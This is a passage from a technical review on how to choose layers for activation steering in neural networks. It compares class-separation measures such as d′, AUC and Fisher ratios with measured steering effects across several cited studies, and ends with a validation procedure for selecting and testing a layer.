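Other methods use separation to exclude layers instead of ranking them. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) project each group's mean activation onto a single direction for the whole network, and steer only at layers where the two projections have opposite signs. In tests on eight language models, their method generally controlled the output better than earlier ones while preserving more of the models' general abilities. The method also replaces addition with a rotation that keeps the activation's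 length constant, so the improvement does not come from the choice of layers alone.

The opposite-sign rule checks whether the two group means project to opposite sides of zero, not how well the groups are separated. A layer with projected means of −0.1 and 0.1 qualifies even if the groups overlap almost completely, and one with means of 5 and 9 doesn't qualify even if the groups are far apart relative to their spread. Adding the same constant vector to every activation could change which layers qualify but would leave d′ unchanged.

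*In-Distribution Steering* does use class separation to choose layers, requiring an F1 score above 0.7. However, it computes the score on the same examples that produced the steering vector, which can inflate the score. It also treats all layers above 0.7 alike, so it doesn't test whether the layer with the highest score is the best one to steer.

### Tests in which separation chose poorly

*TopoSteer* includes the comparison with random layers that Hundia and colleagues left out. It covers five language models and six personality traits, such as conscientiousness, with about 700 pairs of contrasting answers per trait. The table shows the average probability (%) that a model assigned to the answer matching the trait when one layer was steered.

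| Model | No steering | Random layer | Discriminability alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |

Choosing the layer by discriminability alone was worse than choosing at random in three of the five models. The gap was only about 0.3 points in Llama-8B and Qwen-32B, but it was 2.8 points in Qwen-3B, where steering at the chosen layer was worse than not steering at all. When two or three layers were steered at once, choosing by discriminability was worse than choosing at random in seven of ten comparisons, though in one of the seven the gap was just 0.01 points.

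Discriminability is a Fisher-type ratio along the mean-difference direction:

D = B / (B + W),

where B is the scatter between the two groups and W the scatter within them. For two groups of equal size, this works out to

D = d′² / (d′² + 4).

D always rises with d′. For example, a d′ of 2 gives D = 0.5, and a d′ of 4 gives D = 0.8. The two measures therefore rank layers identically when computed from the same activations, so the conflict with Hundia and colleagues must come from differences in the activations, models, behaviours or tests, not from the formulas.

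LayerNavigator, a method from 2025, adds a second term to discriminability. For each pair of contrasting answers, subtracting one activation from the other gives a displacement, δᵢ. The steering vector v is the average of these displacements. As *TopoSteer* describes it, the score of a layer is

S = D + C, where C = mean of cos(δᵢ, v).

The consistency term C is 1 if all the displacements point in the same direction, and lower if they don't. With this term added, the chosen layer beat a random one in all five models, although by only 0.02 points in Qwen-7B.

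TopoSteer's own score measures how widely the displacements vary. TopoSteer standardises each coordinate, treats each displacement as a point, and computes the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of line segments that connects all the points. The score is the tree's total length, and TopoSteer steers at the layer where the tree is longest. Adding the same vector to every displacement doesn't change this length, so the score doesn't directly depend on their average.

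This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the activations lie on one line, and three pairs have displacements of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 at layer 10 and 1, 2 and 3 at layer 20. The displacements average 2 at both layers and all point the same way, so C = 1. If each pair is centred on zero, D is 0.998 at layer 10 and 0.857 at layer 20, so LayerNavigator picks layer 10. The spanning tree is about 0.2 long at layer 10 and, after standardisation, about 1.85 long at layer 20, so TopoSteer picks layer 20.

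*TopoSteer* proves this reversal for a family of activations with fixed group means and fixed standardisation. As variation within the groups grows, the tree gets longer and D falls. The proof shows that the two scores can disagree, but not that a longer tree should mean better steering. A longer tree might mean worse steering, since a single average vector represents varied displacements less well than similar ones.

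In 15 comparisons, covering the five models with one, two or three steered layers, the tree score beat LayerNavigator seven times, tied once and lost seven times. The paper's text reports ten wins, one tie and four losses, but those numbers match a variant that first scales every displacement to length 1.

That variant made the largest difference in Qwen-3B. For conscientiousness, with three layers steered, both discriminability and LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23, which gave the matching answer an average probability of 51.6%. The variant selected layers 33 to 35, close to the output, and reached 84.9%, so here a rule based on separation missed a much better set of layers.

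*TopoSteer* also compares its tree score with a method that learns from trial edits and chooses layers separately for each input. That method averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for the tree score, but took 15.9 minutes rather than 8.4 to run all six tasks. Scoring layers from stored activations saved time but left out useful information that the trial edits provided.

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied three speech recognisers that make more errors for some groups of speakers than others. They trained probes for sex or gender, age and accent at every layer. They then added a vector pointing from the group with more errors towards the group with fewer, and measured whether the recogniser got more words right.

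For two of the recognisers, Whisper and HuBERT, Bourrel and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the largest benefit from steering there at any strength. For sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the probe worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.643, and the probe worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. They concluded that probes can narrow the search in some settings but do not give a general rule for choosing layers.

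In 22 follow-up runs, which the researchers selected after exploring many settings, steering never lowered the word error rate by more than 0.7 percentage points. When the true differences between layers are this small, noise can determine much of their order and pull the correlation towards 0. A near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that probe accuracy and the benefit of steering are unrelated in Whisper.

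The goal of the edit also matters, because an edit can change the concept a probe measures without helping the recogniser identify words. In the third recogniser, Wav2Vec2, one edit was meant to make male voices resemble female ones. It raised the share of men's recordings that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to almost 100%, but the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

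Wang and colleagues report the most striking failure. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a multimodal model with 28 layers, their emotion probes worked best at layer 27, the last one. They added a direction for joy to the activations and scored the model's text with a separate classifier. The table gives the increase in the classifier's average probability of joy over 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Increase | 95% interval |
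|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |
| 18 only | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
| 27 only | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |

A random direction at layer 27, the best layer for reading, increased the probability by 0.019, so steering there had almost no effect beyond that of a random direction. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues emphasise compares steering at four layers with steering at one, and each steered layer received its own added vector, 12% as long as the activation it changed. Between single layers, the gap is about sevenfold, and the intervals are wide and overlap.

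A larger sweep gives better evidence that a layer's position matters. Wang and colleagues steered each of the 28 layers separately and generated 16,800 texts. Steering had the most effect at layer 18 for joy, layer 17 for anger and layer 20 for sadness, and almost no effect in the first six layers or the last three. However, the probe used to choose layer 27 was unusual because they trained it on sound or images and tested it on text. A probe trained and tested on text might have done best at a different layer.

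Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in two more multimodal models. The best layers for reading and steering were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart in the three models. Still, layers with higher probe accuracy tended to respond more to steering, with correlations of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36. Before the comparison, they had decided to call reading and steering dissociated if the correlation was below 0.30 or the best layers were at least five layers apart. All three models met this definition, but only because of the distance between the best layers.

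The distance between peaks is also uncertain when steering barely works. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the third model, adding joy at four layers at once raised the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122, so that model's apparent best layer for steering may just reflect noise. This leaves two models with good evidence for a gap between the peaks.

### Which behaviour, or which layer?

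Some evidence that separation predicts steering comes from comparing behaviours rather than layers. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, on 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits. Steering was more reliable when a behaviour's two groups of activations separated better along the mean-difference direction, and when the displacements of individual examples agreed in direction. But Braun steered every behaviour at the same layer, so we can use the results to judge which behaviours are likely to respond, but not which layer to steer.

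d′ can predict which behaviour is easier to steer without predicting which layer is best for steering it. Suppose one behaviour has a d′ of 6 at every layer and another has a d′ of 2 at every layer. If the first is always easier to steer, d′ perfectly predicts which behaviour will respond better. But because d′ is the same at every layer, it can't identify the best layer for either behaviour, even if some layers work ten times better than others.

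The results of Hundia and colleagues let us check both claims on the same data. In their multiple-choice test, the highest d′ of any layer was roughly 5 to 10 for immediate rewards, corrigibility and hallucination, but only 1.7 to 2.5 for survival instinct and sycophancy. Steering at the best layer raised the score by an average of 48 points for the first three behaviours and 20 points for the other two, which agrees with Braun's finding.

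A higher d′ did not always lead to a better choice of layer. Hallucination had a high d′, but the layer where d′ was highest recovered only 63%, 27% and 53% of the possible gain in the three models. Survival instinct had a low d′, yet the layer chosen the same way recovered 75%, 100% and 100%. A behaviour with well-separated groups may therefore be easy to steer even when d′ is a poor guide to the layer.

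### Probe scores can stay flat while steering changes

If probe scores hardly differ between layers, they are weak evidence for which layer is best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering at ten depths in three language models. Their probes distinguished true answers from false ones for truthfulness, and positive reviews from negative ones for sentiment.

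For a given model and concept, the AUC varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three eighths of the depth onwards, while the effect of steering along the mean-difference direction varied much more. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

| Layer | Truthfulness, AUC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, AUC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
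| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.957 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.427 | 0.979 | 0.457 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

The steering effect for truthfulness is the increase in the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the most likely wrong one, and for sentiment it is the increase in the log-odds of positive words relative to negative ones. The two effects are on different scales, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

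The AUC curves for the two concepts have almost the same shape, rising until layer 14 and then falling slightly, but the steering effects differ. Truthfulness responds most at layer 10 and hardly at all by layer 28, while sentiment responds weakly at layer 10 and strongly from layer 16 to layer 28. The AUC at layer 28 therefore doesn't indicate that steering there works for sentiment but fails for truthfulness.

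Because the AUC can't rise above 1, it could stay nearly flat even if class separation differed greatly between layers. d′ has no such ceiling, but for normally distributed probe scores it also declines only slightly, from about 2.5 to 2.2 along the probe's direction (corresponding to AUCs of 0.960 and 0.937). That decline would hardly suggest the roughly 30-fold fall in the effect on truthfulness between layers 14 and 28.

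Even so, choosing the layer with the highest AUC would have been a reasonable strategy. Across the three models and two concepts, steering at that layer produced between 68% and 94% of the largest effect at any tested depth. The distance between the best layers for reading and steering is a poor measure of how much of the effect is lost by choosing the first. In LLaMA, the two layers were four apart for truthfulness and 14 apart for sentiment, but the losses would have been similar, at 27% and 25%.

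These percentages compare layers at the same relative strength, not at the same level of side effects. Sadeghi and Becker set a separate limit for each layer on the disturbance to unrelated text, so a layer with a large effect in the table may also disturb other outputs more.

### What could reconcile the results?

The table sets the main results side by side, from the most favourable to the least.

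| Study | Contrast used to measure separation | Outcome of the edit | Evidence on choosing by separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* | Reasoning steps with and without progress | Problems solved | Favourable: depths matched in four models |
| Hundia and colleagues | Answers with and without a behaviour | The same behaviour | Favourable: median of 83% of the gain in multiple-choice tests |
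| Sadeghi and Becker | True and false answers, positive and negative reviews | The same concept | Mixed: 68% to 94% of the largest effect |
| Bourrel and colleagues | Groups of speakers | Word errors | Mixed: correlations of 0.643 and 0.004 |
| *TopoSteer* | Answers with and without a trait | The same trait | Unfavourable: worse than random in three of five models |
| Wang and colleagues | Five emotions | Emotion of the generated text | Unfavourable: almost no effect at the best layer for reading |

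The studies may conflict largely because they define success differently. Recovering most of the possible gain is easier than finding the best layer, and both can be easier than beating a random choice if many layers work. In *TopoSteer*, steering a random layer improved on no steering in four of five models. Some of the 83% that Hundia and colleagues recovered may likewise be due to a range of layers that generally work well. If so, their result and the poor performance of discriminability in *TopoSteer* could both be correct.

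Edit strength may also matter. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each layer and used the best one, while *TopoSteer* used a strength of 1 throughout. A layer that needs a stronger edit looks unsuitable at a fixed strength, even if it would work well after tuning. No study has repeated both procedures on the same models and behaviours, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement edit strength explains.

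Some measures also barely change once separation is very good. For normally distributed scores, a d′ of 5 and a d′ of 10 both correspond to an AUC above 0.999. In the multiple-choice tests, d′ reached such values and could rank layers whose AUCs would have been practically identical. This may explain why d′ was useful there even though Sadeghi and Becker's AUC curves were nearly flat.

Another explanation is that separation is better at ruling out early layers than at ranking later ones. In LLaMA, both the AUC and the steering effect were low at layer 4 and rose over the next few layers. That shared rise is enough to produce a positive correlation across the whole network. After that, the AUC stayed high whether the steering effect grew or disappeared. Wang and colleagues also found that separation and steering effect were moderately correlated but peaked at distant layers. If this explanation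 is right, choosing a layer by separation is riskiest when separation peaks near the output, as it did in Qwen2.5-Omni.

Class separation in image classifiers usually peaks there too. A researcher who wants to remove a watermark and picks the layer with the tightest classes is therefore closer to the case where Wang and colleagues saw steering fail than to the one where Hundia and colleagues saw it succeed. As in the speech study, the researcher is also measuring a different property from the one they want to change. The favourable tests, by contrast, measured separation on the behaviour that the edit aimed to change, or on one closely tied to it.

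## Why can a well-separated layer be a poor place to intervene?

A layer can separate its classes very well along directions that the rest of the network barely uses.

### A large difference with a small effect

Let gₖ(h) be the score that the back part of the network gives class k for activation h. If we take a small step of size α along a direction v of length 1, the score changes by about

gₖ(h + αv) − gₖ(h) ≈ α ∇gₖ(h) · v.

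The gradient ∇gₖ(h) gives how fast the score rises with each coordinate of the activation. The formula does not include the class means or the spread within classes, which determine the silhouette, the Fisher ratio and d′. Class separation can therefore affect the result only indirectly, for example through the choice of v.

Suppose layer A has two coordinates, and the mean activation for zebras differs from the mean for horses by (10, 1). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The later layers use only the second coordinate, so the output's gradient is (0, 1). Scaled to length 1, the mean difference is about (0.995, 0.0995). A unit step in that direction changes the output by about 0.1, while a unit step along the second coordinate changes it by 1.

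Layer B has the same spread, but its means differ by only (0, 2), and the later layers again read the second coordinate.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| d′ along the mean difference | 10 | 2 |
| Output change for a unit step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Output change for the whole mean difference | 1 | 2 |

Someone choosing by d′ would pick layer A, where a step of the same length has a tenth of the effect. If the means in layer A moved apart to (100, 1), d′ would rise to 100 and the effect of a unit step would fall to 0.01.

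Layer A looks less bad in the last row of the table. When g is linear, adding the whole mean difference changes the output by the gap between the two classes' average outputs. A working classifier gives its classes different scores, so this step must change the output. The same step may have no effect for a concept that is not a class. For example, if striped and plain horses differ by (10, 0) in layer A, a step of any length along that difference leaves the output unchanged.

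The gradient also differs between outputs, while a layer has only one class separation score. This may be why steering at a late layer of a language model worked for sentiment but not for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's study, even though both were similarly readable there.

### Information that later layers do not use

A large part of a layer can be irrelevant to the output. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) developed a method that describes in words what each neuron (here, one channel of a convolutional network) responds to. They applied it to a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land cover, such as forest, river and highway. In the last of the network's four blocks, the method labelled 41.65% of the neurons "fishing". Removing all of these neurons changed neither the overall accuracy of 95.26%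 nor the accuracy for any of the ten classes.

However, the descriptions came partly from two collections of ordinary photographs. The "fishing" neurons may respond to those photographs but not to satellite images, which would explain why no class was affected. If so, a probe could not have read anything from them there either. The chest X-ray network of Laguna and colleagues is a closer example of unused information, since correcting its readable concepts helped only after they retrained the later layers.

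Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property, projects the probe's directions out of the activations, and trains another probe on what remains. This continues until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common label. The researcher then runs the model on its task with the edited activations. If accuracy falls more than it does after removing the same number of random directions, the model used the property. Elazar and colleagues also concluded that a property is unused if accuracy doesn't fall.

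Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested that second conclusion on a task where they knew which properties mattered. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by one term. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I did not see a dog" does not imply "I did not see an animal". The answer depends on exactly two properties: how the two terms are related, and whether the rest of the sentence preserves or reverses the direction of the inference.

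In one model with 79.8% accuracy, removing either property or both changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Even removing the correct answer, treated as a property, lowered it by only 1.6 points. In another model, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, but removing both properties lowered it by only 1.7. An edit that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the removed property.

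Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the activations hold the same information in many directions and that the method removes too few of them. This doesn't fully explain the result, because if the model's remaining step is linear, as they describe it, and still produces the right answer, then that step is itself a successful linear probe. So either the trained probes missed something or the remaining step is not linear.

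They also tried the reverse, keeping only the probes' directions and discarding the rest. With the directions for the relation between the terms, accuracy rose much faster than with random directions. So the model could use these directions, even though it did not depend on them. For the same reason, if projecting out a watermark's direction leaves a classifier's predictions unchanged, the classifier may still be reading the watermark from other directions.

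### When later layers undo an edit

Even an edit that disrupts a layer's clusters may have little effect on the final output. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) found that in each of five language models answering multiple-choice questions, the activations suddenly clustered by correct answer letter from one layer to the next. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the adjusted Rand index rose from 0.16 at layer 23 to 0.88 at layer 24 on one set of questions.

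They then removed the ten directions with the greatest variance, either at the layer where the clusters appeared or at one of the three layers before it. Removing them at the layer with clusters destroyed the clusters in all five models. The table gives the share of correct final answers on another set of questions.

| Model | No edit | Edit one layer before the clusters | Edit where the clusters appear |
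|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 57.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 69.4% | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 62.3% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.9% | 77.3% | 41.0% |

Qwen3-8B lost only about three points. Its clusters formed again around layer 28, and its accuracy largely recovered. Later layers cannot add information, so they must have used what survived the edit, either in other directions or in the activations of other tokens. Coskun and colleagues don't know why only this model recovered.

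The other four models lost 15 to 38 points, while the same kind of edit did much less damage one layer earlier. This favours choosing a layer by its clusters, but Coskun and colleagues edited the layer where clusters first appeared, which may not be where they are tightest. Destroying an answer is also easier than changing it in a chosen way. When the team strengthened the ten directions instead of removing them, accuracy changed by less than three points at every layer tested.

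The effect of steering can also fade in later layers. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from the model's activations, and the researchers steered at layer 9 because the probes were close to their best there. They first steered with the probe's own weight vector. Probes at later layers initially detected the change, but it disappeared within a few layers and the ratings stayed the same. Steering a span of seven layers with probe weight vectors did change the ratings.

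Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected the edit. The model has residual connections, so an added vector remains until a later layer adds something that cancels it. The change could also seem to vanish without cancellation if the probes at later layers read happiness along different directions. That difference would not explain why the ratings stayed the same, but the ratings would also stay the same if the model made little use of the probe's direction.

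The choice of direction clearly mattered, because steering with the mean difference worked at a single layer, so the experiment is weak evidence against editing at the layer where probes work best. The result fits the earlier example of stripes and brightness, where a probe's vector was good for detecting stripes but poor for adding them.

### Layers that already contain the answer

Some late layers are poor places to intervene because an edit there changes the model's answer directly rather than through the concept under study. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, studied models that answer questions about videos. They trained probes to detect whether the part of the video shown so far contained the evidence needed to answer the question. They wanted to know whether changing this internal signal would make a model answer a question it would otherwise have declined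 for lack of evidence.

Before choosing a layer, Ben-Ami and colleagues measured how well a probe could read the letter of the model's own answer. In late layers, the AUC was above 0.99. Wherever the evidence signal was readable with an AUC above roughly 0.72, the answer letter was also readable, with an AUC of at least 0.90. They ruled these layers out because an edit there could change the output just by changing the letter. When the correct answer always had the same letter, the late direction for "enough evidence" was almost the same as the direction that produces that letter.

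They excluded the late layers because a successful edit there would have been hard to interpret, not because edits there fail. They instead edited a layer near the middle of the network, moving each activation towards that of a matching video that did contain the evidence. This turned 101 refusals into answers in one model and 91 in a second, compared with three and seven for an equally large edit towards the wrong target. Randomising the order of the options strengthened the effect, so it did not come from a link between the evidence signal and a particular answer letter. But moving the activations in the opposite direction had no effect beyond that of the control, so the models may not depend on this signal.

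The last hidden layer of an image classifier can also separate classes well and still be a poor place to intervene. Only a linear map follows it, and under neural collapse the weights of that map align with the class means. Suppose a classifier chooses "truck" over "car" when w · h + b is positive, where h is the layer's activation vector. An edit at this layer can change the prediction only by changing w · h, the total evidence for "truck" over "car".

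Suppose this total is 7 for a watermarked photograph, with 3 from the vehicle and 4 from the watermark. Removing the component along w removes both kinds of evidence, while removing a direction at right angles to w leaves the total at 7. Removing a direction in between generally removes some of both. Subtracting exactly 4 would require reading the watermark from another coordinate and knowing how much it had contributed. At an earlier layer, the watermark and the wheels may still lie along separate directions, so an edit could remove one and keep the other.

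Adding the mean difference at a collapsed last hidden layer works very well if the aim is only to change the classifier's output from "horse" to "zebra". But the same edit would raise the zebra score of any photograph relative to its horse score, so we can't learn how the network recognises zebras from the edit's success.

### Readability and room for later change

Wang and colleagues found that steering an emotion had almost no effect at the layer where their probes read it best. Their explanation is that the emotion must be readable at the layer, and enough of the network must remain after it to turn the change into different output. The emotion isn't yet readable in early layers, and too little of the network remains after the last ones, so steering should work best in between. This matches the peaks in their layer sweep.

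As an illustration, suppose a network has 28 layers and the effect of steering is the product of the two factors:

| Layer | Readability | Share of layers remaining | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 21 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 28 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Readability peaks at layer 28, but the product peaks at layer 14. Across the early layers of such a network, readability can still correlate with the effect of steering, which is consistent with the moderate correlations that Wang and colleagues measured.

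Good separation does not appear in the gradient formula, but it still helps, partly because researchers must estimate the steering direction from a limited number of examples. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and we average 300 inputs per group. Random error adds a vector of length √(2 × 4,096 / 300) ≈ 5.2 to the estimated mean difference. If the true means are 10 apart, the estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the true direction. If they are 2 apart, the similarity is only about 0.36, so most of the steering vector is noise.

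The evidence for the second factor is weaker. A peak in the middle layers is only weak evidence for this account, because almost any account that combines a rising curve with a falling one predicts such a peak. Sadeghi and Becker's result for sentiment also conflicts with this account, because steering still worked at layer 28 of 32.

The difference may come from how the studies measured the output. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the model favoured positive words over negative ones, and a late edit can raise the scores of those words directly. Wang and colleagues judged whole generated texts. An edited activation can affect the processing of later tokens only through the layers after the edit, so an edit at the last layer affects each next word separately and cannot shape how the model processes the rest of the text. How many layers need to follow the edit therefore depends on the goal.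 Turning "horse" into "zebra" in a collapsed classifier needs only the final linear map.

### Finding information and changing it

Locating information with interventions instead of probes might avoid these problems. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this using causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J gets right, such as which country a university is in. They added noise to the name of each fact's subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations at five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Unlike class separation, this measurement depends on the later layers.

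They then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer, to make the model state a false version of each fact. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best at the layers where restoring the activations had the largest effect. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing result alone explained 1.6%.

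These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up at others, so many layers can store a fact, whichever ones the model actually uses.

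*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found closer agreement between tracing and editing in models that generate text by filling in masked words over several steps instead of from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. The two ranges of layers overlapped but did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by measuring the success of edits directly.

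The two studies may be compatible. Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing result for each fact predicted where that fact was easiest to edit. Tracing could identify a region that is useful on average without identifying the best layer for a particular fact. Both studies changed weights, so neither directly tested where to edit activations.

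Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the reverse inference, from a successful edit to where a concept is located. Their language model had 1,024 attention heads, small units that pass information between tokens. They chose the 16 heads where a probe best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding mean-difference vectors at these heads made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. This worked much better than doing the same at 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the chosen heads were special.

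Wang and Veitch then replaced the mean-difference vectors with edits trained to make true answers more likely. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as training that could change all the heads. They also tried 24 randomly selected heads one at a time. Five were each as effective as changing all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

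The gradient formula suggests why the type of edit matters so much. Training can find any direction that later layers respond to, even if true and false answers don't normally differ along it. A mean-difference vector can use only directions along which the two groups differ, and it is noisy where they differ little. Probe accuracy may therefore help a researcher choose where to add a mean-difference vector, but it may not show where the model represents truthfulness or where a trained edit would work best.

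### Edits outside the normal range

The gradient formula holds only for small steps. Suppose a later layer's output rises by the same amount as a coordinate between 0 and 2, then stays flat. For an image where the coordinate is 1, the slope is 1, so the formula predicts that a step of 10 raises the output by 10, but the output rises by only 1. Other outputs may also start to respond to the step, because training never adjusted the later layers for a coordinate that large.

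An edit that is small relative to an activation's length can still be extreme along the steering direction. If a layer has 4,096 independent coordinates that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a typical activation has a length of about 64. A step 12% as long, the strength that Wang and colleagues used at each layer, has a length of about 7.7. That is 7.7 standard deviations along the steering direction, which ordinary inputs would almost never reach. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the same step may be more or less extreme depending on its direction.

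Tight clusters can make the problem worse. Suppose two classes lie 10 units apart and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 along the line between them. An edit that moves an image halfway from one class to the other places it 50 standard deviations from both means, in a region that training images never occupy. The scores still change predictably if only a linear map follows, but several non-linear layers may respond erratically, and class separation does not measure this risk.

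Removing features can have the same effect. In the satellite classifier, Bai and colleagues also removed the neurons their method had labelled "pink" or "purple", 29.74% of the block. Accuracy fell from 95.26% to 24.33%, and for six of the ten classes it fell to zero. They interpret this as evidence that the network relied on a spurious link between these colours and the classes. But the later layers had probably never received activations in which all these neurons were silent at once, so some of the drop may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of colour information. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active neurons would help separate the two explanations.

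Ben-Ami and colleagues limited this problem by taking the size of each edit from the difference between two real activations, one with the evidence and one without. Their controls also show how much edit size can matter. In one analysis, they first compared their edit with a control that changed the same number of units. About a third of the measured effect disappeared when they switched to a control that changed each activation by as much as the edit did.

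## How can a choice of layer be made and tested?

Measures of the activations alone can't establish where an edit will work, so a researcher has to test the choice of layer directly. Suppose the aim is to stop an image classifier from relying on a watermark. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Decide whether to read a property or change the output, because the best layer for one can be a poor layer for the other.
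2. Divide the labelled images into training, validation and test sets, so that each later stage can use fresh images.
3. On the training images, measure how well each layer separates watermarked images from clean ones, ideally within a single class. The separation of the classes doesn't measure this.
4. Keep a shortlist of three to five layers, because differences between the top few are often noise. If they all lie near the output, add one from the middle of the network, where edits have often worked better.
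5. On the validation images, make the actual edit at each shortlisted layer and compare the outcome that matters, such as accuracy on images whose watermark suggests the wrong class. If the aim is only to read the watermark, compare probes instead.
6. Measure the winner once on the test images, because its winning score is probably too high.

### Choosing the data

The three sets must not share examples or near-copies of examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose its detection layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, which means fitting a probe on four fifths of the examples, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been used for scoring. It kept both members of each contrasting pair in the same fifth, so no probe was scored on a near-copy of an example it had been fitted on. Photographs of the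 same animal or patient also need to be kept together.

Validation data should also resemble the intended use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined probes that detect lies in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 80 layers. Two of the probes did best at layers 4 and 5 on a generic validation set, but at those layers they were weak or close to chance in most other tests. The study instead used role-play examples to choose later layers for them.

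### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a network has 30 layers, and a probe at any of them would be right for 90% of all possible images. We test each probe on 100 images. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03.

Some layers will score above 0.90 by luck. If the errors are independent, the highest of 30 scores is on average about 2.04 standard errors above the true value, so we expect the top-scoring layer to score about 0.96. On 100 new images, we would expect the same layer to score 0.90. Comparing its first score with the last layer's expected 0.90 would therefore suggest a six-point advantage that doesn't exist.

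The real inflation is smaller because all layers are tested on the same images, and a hard image tends to be hard at every layer. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45, and the expected best score is about 0.93.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing the layer on test data inflates scores in models of brain recordings, for 36 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case. In nine of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer seemed better than the output only because it was chosen on test data. In 11, an intermediate layer kept a real advantage when chosen on validation data. The largest of these advantages also appeared in a copy of the network with random weights, so it came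 from the architecture and not from training.

In other settings the problem is minor. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared 12 layers per model and found an average inflation of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

A shortlist reduces both the inflation and the computing time. If the training data have already narrowed the choice to three equally good layers, and their validation errors are independent, the best of the three has an expected validation score of about 0.925, compared with 0.96 for the best of 30. But each combination of layer and strength counts as a candidate, so trying five strengths at each of the three layers makes 15 candidates and raises the expected best score to about 0.95. The final test is therefore still necessary.

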